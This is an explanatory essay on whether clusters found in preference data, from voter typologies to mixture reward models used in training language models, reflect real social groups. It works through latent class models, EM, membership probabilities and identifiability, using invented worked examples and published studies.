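# Can Clusters Found in Preference Data Be Trusted as Real Social Groups?

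## What it means to call a preference cluster a real group

Preference clustering sorts people into groups using only what they choose, rank, rate or agree with, and not traits such as age, religion or party. Pollsters have used it on voters for decades. More recently, AI developers have applied it to the people whose judgements they use to train language models. It produces a short list of groups, each with a size and a typical set of answers. Analysts then usually name the groups and write about them as communities with values of their own. Whether that step is sound depends on what calling a group real means, and the word "real" covers at least four claims that need different evidence.

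### Twelve people and four questions

*Preference data* are records of what people chose, ranked, rated or agreed with. A *rater* is anyone whose preferences appear in them: a survey respondent, a paid annotator, a participant in a public consultation. Suppose that twelve raters answer yes or no to four questions about an AI assistant. Should it refuse requests that carry a small risk of harm? Should it attach warnings to medical advice? Should it share an opinion on politics when a user asks for one? Should it say bluntly that a user's work is bad? The answers, invented for the purpose, come out like this:

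| Raters | Refuse | Warn | Share opinion | Be blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev | yes | yes | no | no |
| Eva | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Farid | yes | no | no | no |
| Grace, Hugo, Ines, Jon | no | no | yes | yes |
| Kira | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leo | no | no | yes | no |

Real tables are far larger and have many entries missing. In Polis, an online consultation tool where participants vote on comments, each row holds one participant's votes and each column represents one comment. Many participants never see many of the comments, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* explains.

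A clustering algorithm compares the rows and groups similar ones together. Ana and Ben agree on four questions, Ana and Eva on three, and Ana and Grace on none. The result is two *clusters*, one from Ana to Farid and the other from Grace to Leo. Someone has to choose the number of clusters, *K*, or a rule for setting it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) applies almost the same procedure to eleven real annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in Nigerian Pidgin. Grouping them by how often each pair agreed, with *K* fixed in advance, produced clusters of three, three and five.

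A *mixture model* gives a similar result by assuming that each rater belongs to one of K unseen types and that each type has its own probability of giving each answer. In the example, one type nearly always wants refusals and almost never wants political opinions, and the other has the reverse preferences. When the answers are categories such as yes and no, statisticians call the types *latent classes*. Sorgente (2025) describes a latent class as a subpopulation with its own parameter values, whose members the analyst must infer because membership is unobserved. The model therefore gives each rater a *membership probability* for each class, which is close to 1 for Ana in the cautious class and a little lower for Farid.

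An analyst who starts by setting the number of classes, K, to two will generally get two classes back, whether or not the population contains two kinds of people. Getting two classes is therefore not enough to justify calling them "subpopulations".

### Choosing between two answers

Much of the preference data in AI development has a different form: a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual model of such picks is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every item a score and makes the chance of preferring one item to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

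$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this formula is the standard basis for a *reward model*, which developers train on preference data to score AI outputs. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with high scores.

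The standard Bradley–Terry model has one set of scores for everybody, so it assumes that every user has the same preference between any two responses, as *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) points out. Suppose half the raters score a blunt response two points above a gentle one, and the other half score it two points below. The blunt response wins 88% of the time in the first half and 12% in the second, so 50% overall. A single model will therefore give the two responses equal scores, as if the raters were indifferent, when none of them are. The obvious fix is to give each type of person a separate set of scores, which is how *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets up the problem.

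### Who clusters preferences, and why

Developers cluster raters so that AI systems can serve people who disagree. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derived an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward model and proposed learning a mixture of reward models instead. *MoPLEx* (2026) extends the approach from pairs to longer rankings, using the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry to three or more items. It fits one ranking model per subpopulation, each a small add-on to a shared language model. On data with several rating criteria and annotator subpopulations, it improved ranking accuracy by 15.2% over the simpler baselines.

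Finding clusters of raters requires data that record each rater's judgments separately. HelpSteer2, a public preference data set, at first contained only the mean score from five annotators, which cannot show how the annotators group together. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) welcomes a later release with the individual annotations, because they make mixture reward models possible.

Online consultations use clusters for a more modest purpose. Polis sorts participants into "opinion groups" with k-means, an algorithm that places K centres among the participants and assigns each person to the nearest centre. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* explains that a handful of groups and their key comments are easier to understand than thousands of participants, and that they help people see where they stand and what they have in common with the other side.

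Researchers who study voters want to look beyond party labels. Pew Research Center's *About the Political Typology* (2026) describes the ninth version of a project that began nearly forty years ago. Pew surveyed 10,357 US adults in November 2025 and used their answers to 30 questions to divide the public into nine groups, with names such as Faith First Conservatives and Left-Out Left.

### Four claims

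Someone who says of such clusters that "these are real groups" may be making any of four claims.

The *difference claim* is that a single population with noise does not explain the answers. In the table above, each question splits the twelve raters six to six. If the raters were interchangeable and each answer were a coin toss, all sixteen possible rows would be equally likely, and any given pair of rows would cover one or two raters on average. The two most common rows in the table cover eight. If someone had named those two rows in advance, the odds against their covering that many raters would be roughly 50,000 to one. So the twelve raters do differ in some systematic way.

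The *types claim* is that people fall into distinct kinds and do not merely vary by degree. Each rater's score is the number of permissive answers they gave (no to refusals and warnings, yes to opinions and bluntness). Ana and her three companions score 0, Eva and Farid 1, Kira and Leo 3, and Grace and her companions 4. Nobody scores 2, and that gap is the only sign of two types here. If a thousand more people answered and most of them scored 2, the difference claim would still hold, as long as caution on one question still went with caution on the others. But the types claim would lose its support, because the two clusters would then be the lower and upper parts of a single scale.

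*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) used k-means to divide 348 English-language annotators into three clusters: 75 people who labeled 22% of texts "yes" on average, 224 who did so for 44%, and 49 who did so for 64%. Among the Spanish-language annotators, the rates varied so much that a two-cluster solution put people with rates from 7% to 89% in the same cluster. Chance alone would produce a spread that wide only if each annotator had judged about a dozen texts or fewer, so annotators probably do differ in how readily they answer "yes". But the three English-language clusters may be slices of one continuous range, since cutting an ordinary bell-shaped distribution in three also produces a large middle cluster with a smaller one on either side. These figures give no reason to think that strict and lenient annotators are different kinds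 of people.

The *recurrence claim* is that the same clusters return with new people, new questions and later dates. Types that are distinct in one sample can be absent from the next. In *The Missing Type*, Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024) had 815 Swiss adults make twelve decisions about dividing money with an anonymous stranger. In some decisions a participant could pay to raise the stranger's payoff, and in others to lower it. When the researchers plotted each person's most frequent choices, most people clustered at three points, which is better evidence for types than averages would be. About half (50.8%) equalised payoffs, even when that meant paying to make a richer stranger poorer. Another 34.4% would pay to help but not to harm, and 14.8% mostly kept what they could. The researchers then gave the same task to 65 students in Zurich and ran the same algorithm, but the inequality-averse type,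 which made up half of the adult sample, did not appear. Only one student was at the point where people equalise everything, compared with the 20 to 30 expected if the students had resembled the adults. The researchers attribute this mainly to age and education.

Even two samples of students can produce different clusters. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, fitted a mixture model to the choices of 174 Swiss university students and found strong altruists (about 40%), moderate altruists (about 50%) and a small type that disliked having less than others. They found no purely selfish type, whereas more than half of the Zurich students fell into a selfish cluster. Part of the difference may come from the questions. The moderate altruists would give up only 15 cents to give another person a dollar when they had more than that person, so many of them could look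 selfish in a task that made generosity more expensive.

The *community claim* is that the members of a cluster form a *social group*, meaning that they are connected by ties, a shared identity or common institutions, beyond the similarity of their answers. Clusters can recur well without any such connection. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, studied what appear to be the same Swiss adults from 2017. In 2020 they questioned 467 of them again, along with 916 new people. The three types appeared in all four resulting data sets and also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the estimation. When there were seven options, the three-type model predicted the exact choice between 66.5% and 72.5% of the time, about as often as a model with separate parameters for each person.

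Even the evidence for recurrence has limits. Fehr and colleagues reported three clusters instead of two partly because of stability across data sets, so some of that stability comes from the selection, although choosing the number of clusters could not by itself make four data sets agree on what the three types are. Among the people questioned twice, the selfish share rose from about 10% to 16%. The student results also show that the recurrence claim holds for Swiss adults but not for everyone, so the claim should specify the population. It is still well supported for Swiss adults, but it provides no evidence for the community claim. Each participant divided money on a screen with a stranger whose identity stayed hidden, and the study gives no sign that inequality-averse people in Switzerland know each other, have a name for themselves or would recognise the description.

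American parties are a natural example of communities that show up as preference clusters. Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021), in *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, linked respondents to a 2016 US election survey whenever their answers to eight political questions were close enough, then split the resulting network into two main clusters of 1,818 and 855 people. The larger consisted mostly of Democrats and the smaller mostly of Republicans. Parties have names, offices and members who identify with them. The evidence for a community is that identification, which respondents reported separately and which the eight answers could not have provided.

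The four claims therefore do not build on one another. A party would remain a social group even if its supporters' opinions shaded gradually into those of the other side, with no gap. Finding no clusters also does not show that there are no communities, because a real category can leave no trace in the data. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, gives the example of men and women, who may not differ noticeably in a given attitude survey.

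### Useful without being real

Clusters can be useful even if they fail most of these tests. Hennig separates realist aims, where the researcher wants to discover structure that exists regardless of the analysis, from constructive aims, where the researcher divides up the data for a practical reason. For example, a clothing manufacturer can use small, medium and large sizes even if bodies don't come in three types. Polis can likewise use clusters to summarise a single conversation. Its makers state that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups, and the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* distinguishes an algorithm's output from hypothetical "real world" opinion types that might drive people's responses.

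Pew's wording is less careful in some places than in others. In *How the political typology groups feel about the Republican and Democratic parties* (2026), Pew Research Center refers to "nine distinct groups in the American public", which sounds like the types claim. In *Appendix B* (2026), it acknowledges that the same data allow different solutions depending on the algorithm, the coding of the answers and even the order of the respondents, though the versions it tried shared many features. The political scientist Morris Fiorina told Straight Arrow, in *Not red or blue*, that people at the edge of a cluster might have landed in another one if the survey had included a few other questions. The typology can still serve as a summary of American opinion, but these points count against treating its boundaries as divisions between nine kinds of American.

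Developers usually use preference clusters to predict what people will prefer. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that a component that predicts people's comparisons well may be computationally useful even though it need not correspond to a stable value, a community or a social group. A developer who only wants to guess which response a user will like doesn't need to establish that a cluster is a real group, provided that the guesses hold up for new users.

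The trouble begins when clusters determine how much influence people have. The objective that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed favours whichever type the model serves worst, so the way an analyst draws the clusters affects whose complaints count. Equal weighting has a similar weakness. Wu and Bodhwani note that a perspective can gain influence merely because the analyst has split it in two, without anyone changing their opinion. If the twelve raters are split into two clusters with equal votes, the cautious and the permissive raters each have half the weight. If K is three and the algorithm splits Grace's permissive cluster in two, the permissive raters have two thirds of the weight.

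## How a mixture model sorts people by their answers

Software fits a mixture model by searching for the size and answer probabilities of each type that make the recorded answers most probable. Everything an analyst later reports about the clusters, including who belongs to which, depends on that fit.

### The latent class likelihood

In the latent class model, let $y_{ij}$ be rater $i$'s answer to question $j$, and let $\pi_k$ be the share of raters in class $k$. The probability of rater $i$'s whole row of answers, in the form that *Deciding on the Starting Number of Classes of a Latent Class Tree* gives it, is

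$$P(y_i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{J}P(y_{ij}\mid k)$$

For each class, the formula multiplies the probabilities that a member would give each of the rater's J answers, and weights the result by the size of the class. The sum over all classes is the probability of that rater's full set of answers. The software maximises the likelihood, which is the product of these probabilities over all raters.

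Multiplying the answer probabilities is valid only under *local independence*, the assumption that within a class, one answer doesn't help predict another. Among the twelve raters in the earlier example, those who want refusals also tend to want warnings. In the model, this link comes entirely from class membership, so once we know Ana's class, her answer about refusals should not help us predict her answer about warnings.

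Real answers often break this rule, for example when two questions have nearly the same wording or when members of one class differ in how cautious they are. The model can represent the resulting links between answers only through its classes, so it moves the classes further apart or uses extra classes if the analyst allows them. *Mixture of Latent Trait Analyzers for Model-Based Clustering of Categorical Data* (2013) therefore warns that treating latent classes as clusters in the data may be valid when the model's assumptions are correct, but may not be otherwise.

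### Expectation–maximization

If an analyst knew everyone's class, estimating the answer probabilities would be a matter of counting. If the analyst knew the answer probabilities, Bayes' rule would give each person's probable class. The *expectation–maximization* algorithm, or EM, deals with not knowing either by alternating between the two:

1. The analyst chooses K, and the software picks starting values for the class sizes and answer probabilities, often at random.
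2. In the expectation step, the software computes every rater's membership probability for every class:

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_{j}P(y_{ij}\mid k)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\pi_l\prod_{j}P(y_{ij}\mid l)}$$

3. In the maximization step, it re-estimates the classes. The new size of a class is the average of its membership probabilities. The new probability of an answer is the share of the class that gave it, with each rater counting in proportion to their membership probability.
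4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

A mixture model can sort the twelve raters quickly. The cautious answers are yes to refusals, yes to warnings, no to political opinions and no to bluntness. The model starts with two classes of equal size, one giving the cautious answer to every question with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. Ana, who gave four cautious answers, gets a membership probability of 0.84 for the first class. Farid, who gave three, gets 0.69, and Grace, who gave none, gets 0.16.

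Re-estimation raises the first class's probability of wanting refusals to 0.79 and of wanting warnings to 0.72. The refusal probability rises more because the refusal question separates the raters more cleanly. With these values, Farid's membership probability rises to 0.93, and one round later it is above 0.99. After three rounds, all twelve people have membership probabilities close to 0 or 1, even though the starting values barely distinguished the classes.

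The starting values can still affect the result. If both classes began with the same answer probabilities, every rater would get a probability of 0.5 for each class, and the next step would produce two identical classes again. Less extreme starting values can lead to different solutions. No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is only better than nearby ones. Allman, Baños Cervantes and colleagues (2017) point out in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Latent Class Model through model boundary decomposition* that EM is not guaranteed to find the best solution overall. *hyreg2* (2026), which describes software for models of this kind, advises running the algorithm several times from different starting values and comparing the results.

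Sometimes even the best solution is not unique. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Latent Class Models For Contingency Table Data* (2007) fits two classes to a table of 40 cases and two variables, each with four categories. In one solution, the first class leans towards categories 1 and 2 and the second towards 3 and 4. Another groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and a third groups 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. All three fit equally well, so extra runs cannot show which categories belong together.

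The algorithm never changes K, so it returns as many classes as the analyst asked for, although an unnecessary one may be tiny or nearly identical to another. *Multiple trajectories of alcohol use and the development of alcohol use disorder* fitted every number of classes from 1 to 20 to data on the drinking of young Swiss men. Measures based on the membership probabilities supported both the 6-class and the 12-class solutions, and the researchers chose the 6-class one because it was easier to interpret.

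### Two types and a handful of comparisons

Suppose that two types really exist and are equally common. When raters compare a cautious response with a bolder one, the first type picks the cautious response with probability 0.8 and the second type with probability 0.3. One rater picks it in two comparisons out of three. The membership probability for the first type is

$$\frac{0.8^2\times 0.2}{0.8^2\times 0.2+0.3^2\times 0.7}=\frac{0.128}{0.128+0.063}\approx 0.67$$

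That assignment is uncertain, and it depends on how common each type is. If only one rater in ten belonged to the first type, a rater who made the same three choices would have an 18% chance of belonging to it.

Twenty comparisons are enough to classify most raters. A rater with 13 cautious choices has a 98% probability of belonging to the first type, and a rater with 10 has a 6% probability. Each cautious choice in place of a bold one multiplies the odds by more than nine, so only raters with 11 or 12 cautious choices remain in doubt, at 38% and 85%. Multiplying the odds this way assumes local independence. If two of the comparisons are the same question in different words, the formula counts the same evidence twice.

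K-means assigns each person to the nearest of its K centres, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This resembles EM, except that each person belongs wholly to one cluster at every stage, even in doubtful cases. With centres at 0.8 and 0.3, a rater who made 12 cautious choices out of 20 belongs to the first cluster just as fully as one who made 20. The standard version also ignores how common each type is when it assigns people. A mixture model records how uncertain each assignment is, which makes its output look more trustworthy when that uncertainty is small.

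### Confident assignments without types

Now suppose there are no types. Each rater has a personal probability $p$ of picking the cautious response, and $p$ varies smoothly across the population, with a density proportional to $p(1-p)$. This density has a single peak at $p = 1/2$ and no gaps. Each rater makes 20 comparisons, and an analyst fits two classes.

In a large sample, EM finds two classes of equal size, one choosing cautiously about 70% of the time and the other about 30%. About four in five raters have a membership probability above 96% for one of the classes. Raters' probability of belonging to their most likely class averages 94%. If each rater made only three comparisons, that average would be 81%. The population is the same in both cases, so the extra confidence comes entirely from having more answers per person.

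This is because the formula compares only the classes in the model. A rater whose true probability is 0.6 will typically make 12 cautious choices, and those choices are about 30 times as likely from someone at 0.7 as from someone at 0.3. The model therefore gives the rater a 97% probability of belonging to a class that does not describe them. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for detecting test questions that work differently for different groups, states that membership probabilities quantify uncertainty "under the fitted model". They show which class fits a person better, assuming the classes exist.

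Researchers often use these probabilities as evidence that their classes are distinct. *An introduction and tutorial to model-based clustering in education* (2023) reports a suggested cutoff of 0.8 for the average membership probability as a sign of "well-separated clusters". It also describes a summary called entropy, which for N raters is

$$E=1+\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_{ik}\log\gamma_{ik}}{N\log K}$$

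Entropy in this sense is 1 when every assignment is certain and 0 when every rater is equally likely to belong to each class. The tutorial treats values above 0.6 as acceptable. The population without types scores 0.94 on the first measure and 0.81 on the second, so it passes both tests comfortably. *Describing complex disease progression using joint latent class models* (2022) criticizes entropy because it uses only the membership probabilities and "completely neglects the fit of the model".

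High membership probabilities are easy to misread, as two published studies show. *Heterogeneous profiles of self-directed learning competencies among post-2000s Chinese nursing students* sorted students into three classes with average membership probabilities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, and took this as confirmation that "class boundaries are sharp", but it also notes that the classes differ mainly in overall score. *A study on the correlation between family dynamic factors and depression* chose a two-class solution partly because its membership probabilities were high (98% and 96%), and named the classes the "low" and "high" family dynamics groups. In both cases, a smooth scale cut into pieces would produce the same pattern, so the high probabilities are not evidence that the students or families come in distinct kinds, although they may.

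### Mixtures of raters in AI training

In AI training, a cluster of raters can have its own language model. The clearest example is EM-DPO (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*), which combines EM with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on people's comparisons of responses without first training a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more probable it is under the language model being trained than under the starting model.

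EM-DPO keeps K language models, one for each supposed type of rater. In the expectation step, it uses each model's scores to calculate how probable a rater's choices would be if the rater belonged to that type. It then uses these probabilities to give the rater a weight for each type, with the same formula as the latent class model. In the maximization step, it averages the weights across raters to update the type sizes, and trains every model on everybody's comparisons in proportion to those weights. If a rater has weights of 0.67 and 0.33, each of their comparisons counts two thirds in training the first model and one third in training the second. K identical copies of one language model would never separate, so the researchers take the initial assignments from k-means. They run five rounds, after which a further step can merge the K models under a fairness rule.

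One test of EM-DPO used simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of 1,500 training users answered 32 questions by drawing at random from the real distribution of answers in their country. The best EM-DPO model for each country predicted choices with 71% to 77% accuracy. A single model for everyone reached 68% to 75% and slightly outperformed EM-DPO for Indonesia and Mexico. Separate models trained on k-means clusters came within one percentage point of EM-DPO in every country. EM-DPO led more clearly on the size of the score gap between chosen and rejected responses.

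Those simulated people differ only by country and chance, so their data fit a latent class model by design. Success on them shows that EM-DPO can serve types when they exist, but not that human raters have types. The researchers treat K, the number of types, as a setting to tune, and in a second test their tuning favoured four types when they had created only three. They also concede that real preferences "most likely lie on a continuous spectrum", and defend discrete types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret and needs less data.

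Other methods make weaker assumptions. In PAL, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, introduced, each person has an *ideal point*, a position in a space of possible responses, and prefers whichever response is nearer to it. The method learns K prototype points $p_k$ and places person $i$ at a weighted average of them:

$$a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,p_k,\qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}=1$$

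Although PAL's weights look like membership probabilities, they describe where a person sits between prototypes. A membership probability of 0.6 would instead mean a 60% chance that the person belongs to a particular type. PAL therefore allows for types, if everyone sits at a prototype, but does not require them. Training starts from random prototypes and weights, measures the distance from each person's point to the two responses in a comparison, and adjusts everything to bring the preferred response closer. For a new person, PAL keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights, from a few comparisons.

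PAL's advantage depends heavily on whether researchers built the group differences into the data. When they added colour filters to images to create two groups with opposite tastes, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, against 75.4% for a model with one set of preferences. On real comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, going from one prototype to five raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7% for raters already in the training data. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to data sets whose strict rating instructions suppress differences between people. The raters may also have differed little in ways the model could find.

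*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses no list of types and instead describes each person by a continuous hidden variable, a short list of numbers. One network, the encoder, takes a few of the person's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over that variable. A reward model then takes the variable and a response as inputs, so the same response can score differently for different people. Training rewards accurate predictions of people's choices and penalises encoder outputs that are far from a fixed bell-shaped distribution.

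A model that doesn't assume types of people can still reveal them. Poddar and colleagues simulated two kinds of user, one preferring the more helpful response and the other the more honest one, and removed the pairs on which the two agreed. Accuracy was 50% with a single reward model and 75% with their model, which includes a hidden variable for each user. A plot of that variable showed the two kinds of user in separate clusters. This is better evidence of types than the output of a model that has to divide people into K classes, although the plotting method, t-SNE, can exaggerate gaps between clusters. As with EM-DPO, the researchers had built the two kinds of user into the data.

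PREC, a method for robots, returns to a fixed number of clusters for practical reasons. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that a company cannot validate a separate control policy for every user of, say, a powered exoskeleton, so it should choose K, the number of clusters, based on how many policies it can manage. PREC first learns to represent movements from recordings without any ratings. It then repeatedly assigns each user to the cluster whose reward model best explains their "good" and "bad" labels and retrains the reward models. Each user counts fully towards their assigned cluster and at 5% strength towards the others, which stabilises clusters with few members. Finally, PREC trains one policy per cluster.

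PREC requires users who are similar enough to share a policy, but they don't have to fall into distinct groups. Kim and colleagues tested it on simulated users, each with their own weights on three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency. Some populations formed two or three groups, and others were scattered at random. PREC divided every population into two, three and five clusters, as instructed.

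In one simulated environment with 10 to 50 labels per user, PREC clearly outperformed both a single policy for everyone and a separate policy for each user. With 500 labels per user, the separate policies gave higher average satisfaction. Clustering helped when labels were scarce because it let similar people pool them, and pooling can work just as well when people vary along a continuum as when they fall into distinct types.

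## When the answers cannot determine the clusters

A mixture model can fail even with unlimited data. If two different sets of types would produce the same answers in the same proportions, surveying more people in the same way cannot show which set is right. EM will still return one of them, and its output will not show that the other fits equally well.

Write $\theta$ for everything the model has to estimate: the sizes of the types and their answer probabilities or scores. Write $P_\theta$ for the distribution of answers that results. The model has the property of *identifiability* if, for any two parameter values,

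$$P_\theta=P_{\theta'}\ \Longrightarrow\ \theta=\theta'$$

up to relabelling the types, since swapping the names "type 1" and "type 2" changes nothing of substance. As Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, explain, the definition starts from hypothetical exact knowledge of $P_\theta$ and asks whether one could in principle recover $\theta$. Sampling error and the weaknesses of EM are separate problems.

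Many mixture models fail this test for some parameter values but still have *generic identifiability*, which means that the failures occupy a set of measure zero, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. A point chosen at random on the sheet almost never falls exactly on the line, so Allman and colleagues consider generic identifiability sufficient for most data analysis. It is less reassuring when real populations tend to fall close to the line, as they may when two camps want opposite things.

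### Opposite tastes that cancel out

Chidambaram and colleagues, who developed EM-DPO, give the simplest example. Suppose that each rater scores a response by adding up its features, such as relevance and style, with personal weights $\beta$. Half the raters have weights $\beta$ and the other half have $-\beta$. Each rater makes one comparison. If the first half score one response $t$ points above another, the second half score it $t$ points below, and the share of all raters who choose it is

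$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(t)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-t)=\tfrac12,\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

because $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$. Every pair of responses splits 50–50, like the blunt and gentle responses in the first section, whether the two camps disagree mildly or fiercely.

The camps don't have to be equal in size. If 60% of raters have weights $\beta$ and 40% have $-\beta$, the share choosing the first response is

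$$0.6\,\sigma(t)+0.4\,\bigl(1-\sigma(t)\bigr)=0.2\,\sigma(t)+0.8\times\tfrac12$$

The right-hand side describes a population in which 20% have weights $\beta$ and 80% are indifferent. One analyst could report a society divided 60 to 40 and another a small interest group among people who don't care, and both descriptions would fit the data perfectly.

Single comparisons reveal only the balance between people with a given taste and people with the opposite taste. Replacing equal numbers of both with indifferent people would not change the proportion choosing each option. The problem extends well beyond populations split into perfectly opposed camps, because when tastes vary smoothly in every direction, nearly every taste has an opposite that other people hold.

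### A third option

Offering three responses instead of two can reveal the disagreement, even when each rater answers only once. Suppose one camp scores three responses at 2, 0 and −2, and an equally large camp scores them at −2, 0 and 2. Each camp picks the middle response only 12% of the time, so it gets 12% of all choices and the other two get 44% each. If nobody had a preference, each response would get a third. The middle response is chosen less often because it is neither camp's favourite.

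A series expansion shows what the third option adds. For small score gaps, the average share choosing the first of two responses is

$$\frac12+\frac{E[t]}{4}-\frac{E[t^3]}{48}+\dots$$

where $E$ denotes the average over raters. With three responses scored at $t$, 0 and $-t$, the average share choosing the middle one is

$$\frac13-\frac{E[t^2]}{9}+\dots$$

The average of $t$ is zero both when nobody cares and when two groups' opposite preferences cancel out. The average of $t^2$ distinguishes these cases because it is zero only when nobody cares. But the formula for two responses contains only odd powers of $t$, so pairs can't show how much people differ.

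One set of three responses would not be enough to recover the full distribution of tastes. A middle share of 24% could come from two camps with score gaps of 1, or from a mixture of stronger camps and indifferent people. *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves that choices among three or more options determine the full distribution of weights if the features of the options vary enough. Chidambaram and colleagues apply this theorem to language models and list its conditions. The features must vary over an open region around zero, so that each can change separately. The weights must be independent of which prompts and responses a rater sees. Extreme weights must also be rare enough for averages such as $E[\beta^2]$ and $E[\beta^3]$ to determine the distribution, as they do for most common distributions, including the normal.

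Randomly assigning prompts helps keep them independent of raters' tastes, but letting raters write their own could break that independence, since people with different tastes may ask about different things. The theorem also assumes a specific formula for converting scores into choices, and that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general reward models as an open question.

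Their own test suggests that the theorem is far from a practical guarantee. They simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated user choose once among descriptions of behaviour. For the two opposed personalities, EM-DPO predicted choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy when trained on pairs, and with 58.4% accuracy for both when trained on sets of three. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so adding a third option left most of the gap.

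### Several answers from the same person

Another solution is to keep each rater's answers together. In the example with two equal camps and score gaps of 2, suppose each rater compares a blunt and a gentle response twice, on different prompts. Raters pick the same kind of response both times in 79% of cases, compared with 50% if nobody had a preference. Each comparison on its own still splits 50–50, so omitting rater identities from the data set removes the evidence that the camps exist.

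Chidambaram and colleagues also show that enough varied comparisons can determine a single rater's weights. For each pair, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first response equals $\beta$ times the difference in features. If there are as many independent feature differences as weights, these equations have a unique solution. However, the calculation needs the rater's choice probabilities, and one answer shows only which response the rater chose. A realistic reward model may also have thousands of features, which would require an impractical number of comparisons per person.

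Looking for a few shared types takes much less data, because the data from all raters of a type is used to estimate that type's weights. EM-DPO takes this approach and clusters raters. *MoPLEx* clusters rankings instead and assigns each one separately, so two rankings by the same person can end up in different clusters, and nothing in the model connects them.

### Four responses, ranked three at a time

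*MoPLEx* uses the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person ranks responses by choosing the best one, removing it, and choosing again from the rest. If the responses have scores $r_1,\dots,r_m$, the probability of ranking them in the order 1 to $m$ is

$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ m)=\prod_{t=1}^{m-1}\frac{e^{r_t}}{\sum_{l=t}^{m}e^{r_l}}$$

Suppose $e^r$ is 5 for response A, 3 for B and 2 for C. A comes first with probability 5/10, and B then beats C with probability 3/5, so the order A≻B≻C has probability 0.3.

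Longer rankings carry more information, but they can still be too short. In the example that *MoPLEx* gives, half of the rankings come from a cluster with the order A≻B≻C≻D and half from one with the order B≻A≻D≻C. The alternative is two equal clusters with the orders A≻B≻D≻C and B≻A≻C≻D. If each ranking covers only three of the four responses, both explanations predict the same data:

| Responses ranked | ABCD and BADC | ABDC and BACD |
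|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | half ABC, half BAC | half ABC, half BAC |
| A, B, D | half ABD, half BAD | half ABD, half BAD |
| A, C, D | half ACD, half ADC | half ACD, half ADC |
| B, C, D | half BCD, half BDC | half BCD, half BDC |

The explanations differ only on whether people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no set of three responses contains both pairs. Having people rank all four responses would show which explanation is correct, as would asking the same person to compare A with B and then C with D, if the analyst keeps the two answers together.

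The table is also compatible with there being no clusters. A single population in which everyone puts A and B above C and D, but orders A and B at random and C and D at random, would produce the same rankings of three responses. Data like these do not support even the difference claim, that people vary in some systematic way.

*MoPLEx* uses artificial data to test how ranking length affects the accuracy of cluster assignments. Each response is a list of K integers, and each cluster ranks responses by a different integer in the list. The paper trains a small language model on these rankings and measures how often it assigns new rankings to the correct cluster. When each ranking contained only two responses, accuracy was close to random guessing for K of 3 and 4, even with 100,000 rankings. Accuracy rose as rankings became longer.

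Part of that rise has nothing to do with identifiability, because clusters often agree on a pair. If the integers in a list are independent and never tie, an analyst who knew exactly how each of three clusters ranks responses could still assign only 58% of single pairs to the right cluster, compared with 84% of rankings of three responses. The result for pairs is still a clear failure, because random guessing gives 33%, well below the 58% ceiling.

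*MoPLEx* tries to solve the problem by generating extra responses and placing them below the ones that people ranked. On a data set with rankings by four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, it assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right criterion, compared with about 27% for three methods based on pairwise comparisons, including EM-DPO. Without the generated responses, its accuracy in predicting which of two responses ranks higher fell from 75.0% to 70.7%. But the extra responses can't add evidence about how people differ, because their positions are assumed and nobody ranked them. The clusters in this test were also known criteria, not groups of people.

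### How many alternatives are enough

The general result behind the example comes from Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*. They proved that a mixture of K Plackett–Luce models is not identifiable if

$$m\le 2K-1$$

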